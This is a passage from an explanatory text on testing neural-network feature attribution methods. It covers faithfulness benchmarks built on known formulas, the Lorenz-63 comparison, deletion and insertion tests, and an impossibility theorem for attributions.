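The manipulated feature was one of the model's inputs, but the building-energy case shows that an error can also come from something the model never received. Idé and colleagues had a month of hourly data from an office building in India and a commercial model that predicted its electricity use from 12 weather and time variables. The predictions were badly wrong on 2 October and from 18 to 20 October, and the building's managers wanted to know whether equipment was at fault.

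The researchers could not use integrated gradients or Shapley values because they had neither the training data nor a sensible baseline. LIME's scores followed much the same weekly pattern throughout the month. The likelihood compensation scores stood out on the anomalous days. Around Thursday 19 October, they highlighted the time of day and the variables for Saturday and Sunday, and the electricity use at that time would have been normal for a weekend.

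The 19th and 2 October were both national holidays. Idé and Abe conclude that the equipment was probably fine and that the model lacked full calendar information. The calendar variables the method highlighted were all correct, since the 19th really was a Thursday. Changing them to weekend values would have fixed the prediction, but the remedy was to give the model a list of holidays.

This example covers only one building and one month, and the researchers chose the penalties λ and ν to suit the experts' preferences. Still, the method provided a specific clue, though identifying the cause also required a calendar.

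## Testing attributions against known answers

The building's managers could check their explanation against a calendar. Most attributions can't be checked this way because nobody knows the right way to split the output in advance. Mamalakis and colleagues point out that even a linear model has no single correct split until we choose a baseline. Comparing methods doesn't show which one is correct either. Direct contributions and patching ranked the layers of a reward model differently, and neither ranking could be used to verify the other.

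People therefore often judge an explanation by whether it looks sensible. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes, 2021) gives the example of a heat map that highlights a cat's ears. The map makes sense to a human, but it doesn't prove that the network recognised the cat by its ears. Researchers use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how well it matches what the network does.

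To test whether an attribution method is faithful, we can invent a formula, train a network on data generated from it, and compare the method's attributions with the formula. If they differ, the method may have described the network wrongly, or it may have correctly described a network that learned something other than the formula.

Suppose the formula is 3x₂, and x₁ always equals x₂ in the training data. At (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the formula's contributions are 0 and 3. A network could fit the data perfectly by learning 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂. Integrated gradients (IG) would then give 1.5 and 1.5, which is right for the network but not for the formula. If the network learned 3x₂ instead, conditional Shapley values would also be 1.5 and 1.5, which would mislead anyone who wants to know which input the network uses. Because the attributions are the same in both cases, we can't tell by comparing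 them with the formula whether the network learned a different function or the attribution method gave credit to an input the network doesn't use.

The same ambiguity affects studies of real data. In *Signal or noise?*, networks trained from different random seeds all classified heart recordings accurately, but their attributions had an average correlation of only 0.52. The study counts this against the attribution methods, citing implementation invariance. But that principle applies to networks that compute the same function, and networks with similar accuracy don't necessarily do so. The attributions may differ because the networks compute different functions.

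### Formulas that add up

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes built a test from a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature. Each map has 458 grid points, with correlations between points taken from real observations. A separate piecewise linear function for each point, with five bends, converts the temperature there into a contribution, and the output is the sum of these contributions. Every function is zero at zero, so with a baseline of zeros the true contribution of each point is the value of its function.

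They trained a network on 900,000 of the maps. On the other 100,000 it explained just over 99% of the variation in the output, compared with 65% for a linear model. The table shows how well the attributions matched the true contributions:

| Model | Method | Average correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Gradient | about 0 |
| Network | Gradient times input | about 0.8 |
| Network | Integrated gradients | about 0.8 |
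| Network | Removal difference | about 0.8 |
| Network | Basic LRP | about 0.8 |
| Linear model | Gradient times input | about 0.55 |

The gradient's score of zero doesn't make it a bad method, since it measures sensitivity and the test asks for contributions.

The last row uses a linear model and a baseline of zeros, so gradient times input gives the model's contributions exactly, and the whole shortfall comes from what the model learned rather than from the attribution method. The network's shortfall probably has a similar cause. If the network were perfectly additive, its removal differences would be exact contributions, so a correlation of 0.8 would mean that it had learned different contributions from those in the formula. Neighbouring points have similar temperatures, so a network can assign part of one point's contribution to another and lose little accuracy.

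The benchmark also revealed a fault in one LRP rule, which passes on only the positive parts of each neuron's input, so all its attributions have the same sign as the prediction. For one map with a positive prediction, the rule gave positive relevance to the whole Atlantic Ocean, although the Atlantic had lowered the output. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* applies the same kind of additive benchmark to convolutional networks.

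In Zaqy and Bent's test with two-part images, one half of the image sets only the vector's length, so it can't change the predicted angle, whatever the network's weights. Any attribution of the angle to that half is therefore an error in the explanation. But we know only that this half should get zero, not how to divide the rest of the attribution.

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) uses additive formulas to study why popular methods rank features differently. Koenen and Wright trained 200 networks for each setting, usually with 12 independent features. For each feature, they measured the correlation between its attributions and its true effects across 1,000 test cases.

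When the inputs were scaled to have a mean of zero, IG, DeepLIFT and fast approximations of Shapley values all followed the true effects closely. Gradient times input did well on linear effects but poorly on curved ones. Koenen and Wright conclude that most disagreement between methods comes from different baselines. Suppose a formula adds x₁, which averages 0, and x₂, which averages 2. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, a baseline of zeros gives them attributions of 1 and 2, while a baseline of averages gives them 1 and 0, so the ranking reverses. Koenen and Wright's correlations with the true effects don't reflect this change, because it subtracts the same amount, 2, from every attribution of x₂.

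However, their formulas had no interactions, which also cause methods to disagree. In the auction, IG and Shapley values give different splits even with the same baseline.

Koenen and Wright also found that plain gradients are good at identifying which features affect the output. When only 10 of 20 features had an effect, gradients identified those 10 almost perfectly for linear effects, and did very well for nonlinear effects even with little training data.

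### The Lorenz-63 study

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* tests attributions on a system with interactions. The Lorenz-63 system is a simplified model of convection from 1963 and a standard example of chaos. Three numbers describe its state, and they change over time according to

dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Over time, the state traces a butterfly shape with two lobes. A small change in the starting state barely affects the forecast on either lobe, but near the centre a small change in x or y can send the state to the other lobe.

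The researchers trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead. It explained 99.99% of the variation in the test data (R² = 0.9999). The network has three inputs and three outputs, so each method gives nine attributions per state.

To get reference values that don't depend on the network, they used what meteorologists call the tangent-linear model. It describes how small disturbances δx, δy and δz grow:

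dδx/dt = 10(δy − δx)
dδy/dt = (28 − z)δx − δy − xδz
dδz/dt = yδx + xδy − (8/3)δz

If we disturb one input at a time and follow these equations for 0.25 time units, we get the slope of every output with respect to every input. The study builds a reference for each family of methods from these slopes:

| Reference | Methods it matches |
|---|---|
| Slope | Gradient |
| Slope × input | Gradient times input, three LRP rules |
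| Average slope along a line from the baseline × distance from the baseline | Integrated gradients, exact Shapley values |

It compared the methods with the references at 500 states, using four scores. They measure whether the signs agree, whether the most influential input is the same, whether the three inputs have the same order, and whether the sizes are correlated. Each family scored highest against its own reference. The study gives these ranges for two of the scores:

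| Score | Matching reference | Mismatched reference |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of signs | 0.90–1.00 | 0.65–0.76 |
| Correlation of sizes | 0.86–0.99 | 0.19–0.33 |

The range of 0.86 to 0.99 excludes the LRP rule that keeps only positive contributions. Across the 500 states, this rule's attributions correlated at 0.68 with gradient times input, compared with 0.95 for the other two LRP rules. All the methods were applied to the same network, so this gap comes from the rule and not from what the network learned.

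The match also varied from state to state. For six of the seven methods, the attributions were closest to the matching reference where one direction of disturbance grew much faster than the others, as it does in the unstable region between the lobes. Forecast errors were somewhat larger there. The attributions differed most from the physics on the stable lobes, where the network forecasts best.

The study attributes the mismatch to the slow growth of disturbances on the lobes, which lets a network forecast well even when its slopes there are wrong. At least for the gradient and gradient times input, the mismatch must come from what the network learned, because software computes the network's slopes exactly and the reference uses the same formula with the true slopes.

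Part of the pattern may come from how the study measured the mismatch. It used 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the attributions and the reference, which exaggerates errors where the slopes are small. If a network gets the first of two slopes right but gives the second as 1 instead of 0, the mismatch is 0.005 when the first slope is 10 and 0.29 when it is 1. The slopes are smaller on the lobes, so the network may not have made larger mistakes there. The link between forecast error and the shape of the slopes was also weak, with a rank correlation of 0.23. Still, an R² of 0.9999 doesn't guarantee that a network's attributions match the physics everywhere.

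Real weather has no exact equations to compare with, but conventional weather models can provide approximate slopes. In one of two such comparisons the study reviews, an AI model and a physical model both traced the growth of Cyclone Xynthia to the same narrow band of moisture. In the other, an AI model's sensitivity to moisture was about ten times too large. Its slopes were numerically exact, so the error was in the response the network had learned.

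### Deletion tests

Most networks have no known formula to compare with, so researchers often use deletion tests instead. They rank the features by attribution, replace them with baseline values one at a time, and record the output after each step. Insertion tests start from the baseline and add the features back. If the ranking is good, the first few features should account for most of the change.

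For a classifier, deleting important features should lower the score of the predicted class. In regression, deleting them can move the output either way. If a house's age contributes −30 measured from zero, deleting it raises the predicted price, so the increase doesn't mean the attribution is wrong.

Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024), in *BEExAI*, a software library for comparing attribution methods, deal with this by ignoring signs. They rank features by the size of their attributions and record the size of each change in the output. But opposite contributions can then cancel. Suppose three features contribute +50, −50 and +10 to an additive model:

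| Order of deletion | Size of the total change after each step | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| +50, −50, +10 | 50, 0, 10 | 60 |
| +10, +50, −50 | 10, 60, 10 | 80 |
| +50, +10, −50 | 50, 60, 10 | 120 |

Deleting the largest contributions first (first row) gives a lower score than deleting the smallest first (second row). Deleting contributions in order from most positive to most negative gives the highest score.

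*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) instead measures the area between the curve of outputs and a straight line from the first output to the last. The paper gives a condition under which sorting features by Shapley value produces the best area, and an example where it doesn't. Across six methods and two datasets, KernelSHAP had the best areas overall, followed closely by IG. The best ranking for deletion can differ from the best for insertion, so the paper suggests adding the two areas.

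A function may have no feature ranking that is best at every step. One example is f = x₁x₂ + 0.6x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros. If we insert only one feature, x₃ is the best choice because it adds 0.6. If we insert two, x₁ and x₂ are best because together they add 1. A ranking that starts with x₃ can't have x₁ and x₂ as its first two features. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) defines the best ranking as the one with the best area under the curve, and examines when that ranking's first n features are also the best n for every n.

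Like interventional Shapley values, deletion tests can run the network on unrealistic inputs, so a change in the output may reflect how the network handles such inputs rather than how important the deleted feature is. Physical laws link many weather variables, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* suggests changing whole groups of them, such as those that make up a weather front.

A deletion test shows what a network uses, which may differ from what is associated with the quantity it predicts. Suppose one sensor measures temperature plus electrical interference and a second measures only the interference. A network can subtract the second reading from the first to get the temperature. The second reading has no correlation with the temperature, but deleting it would ruin the prediction. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization*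 criticises Shapley values, IG, LRP and deletion tests for giving importance to suppressor variables, but doing so is correct if we want to know what the network uses.

Different tests can also favour different methods. Sithakoul and colleagues compared six methods for neural networks on more than 50 datasets. Shapley values estimated by sampling ranked first on at least 59% of the datasets for each of four faithfulness scores, but plain gradients ranked first most often on another score, infidelity. The researchers also recommend running the tests on random attributions to show what score a method could get by chance.

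### An impossibility theorem

People often use attributions to predict how the output would respond to a change in the input. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether raising their credit score would help. This question has a definite answer, which we can find by changing the input and running the model again. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) proves that many attribution methods can't reliably answer such questions.

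Two models with a single input are enough to show the problem. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Attribution at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 2x − 4 ReLU(x − 0.75) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output minus the baseline's output, which is 1 for both models. A small increase in the input raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, and we can't tell from the attribution which will happen.

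The theorem extends this to any number of features. It makes three main assumptions:

- The method is complete, and in an additive model it gives each feature the same attribution as it would if that feature's term were the whole model. IG and SHAP both meet these conditions.
- The baseline includes values outside the small range of changes that the user cares about.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and are made of a few linear pieces elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition.

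Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the attributions whether the output rises or falls with a feature. By the theorem, the rule's lowest success rate on any rising model and its lowest on any falling model can't add up to more than 100%, a total that flipping a coin already reaches with 50% on each. As in the example, the proof keeps the function's behaviour near the input and changes the function further away until the attribution has the required value.

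A contribution of 1 correctly accounts for the difference between the outputs at 0 and 1 in both models, but it is a mistake to use it to predict what happens at 1.1. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that made this kind of inference. It concluded from Shapley values near zero that some eligibility rules had no effect on a measure of survival.

The theorem is also a worst-case result, and attributions may be more reliable for trained networks than for the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore studied a simple family of models, axⁿ − x, where a is random and the input is 1. For a range of baselines, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time.

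They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and IG were close to random guessing in almost all the tests, at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at detecting which features had a large effect. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. Only one of the eight datasets, on the age of shellfish, was a regression problem.

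The gradient does answer the question for small enough changes. In the example, it is 1 for the first model and −2 for the second. For larger changes it can also fail, because the function's slope may change.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters within a certain range, we can try random values in that range and see whether the output changes. If the model's slope never exceeds L, the probability that n random values reveal an effect of at least ε within a range of width δ is

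1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For a maximum slope of 1, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, five queries give a probability of about 92%. The number of queries needed rises quickly if several features can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a similar test needs about 20,000. They expect more efficient tests to be possible for models with more structure, but proving which questions can be answered reliably with such tests is still an open problem.
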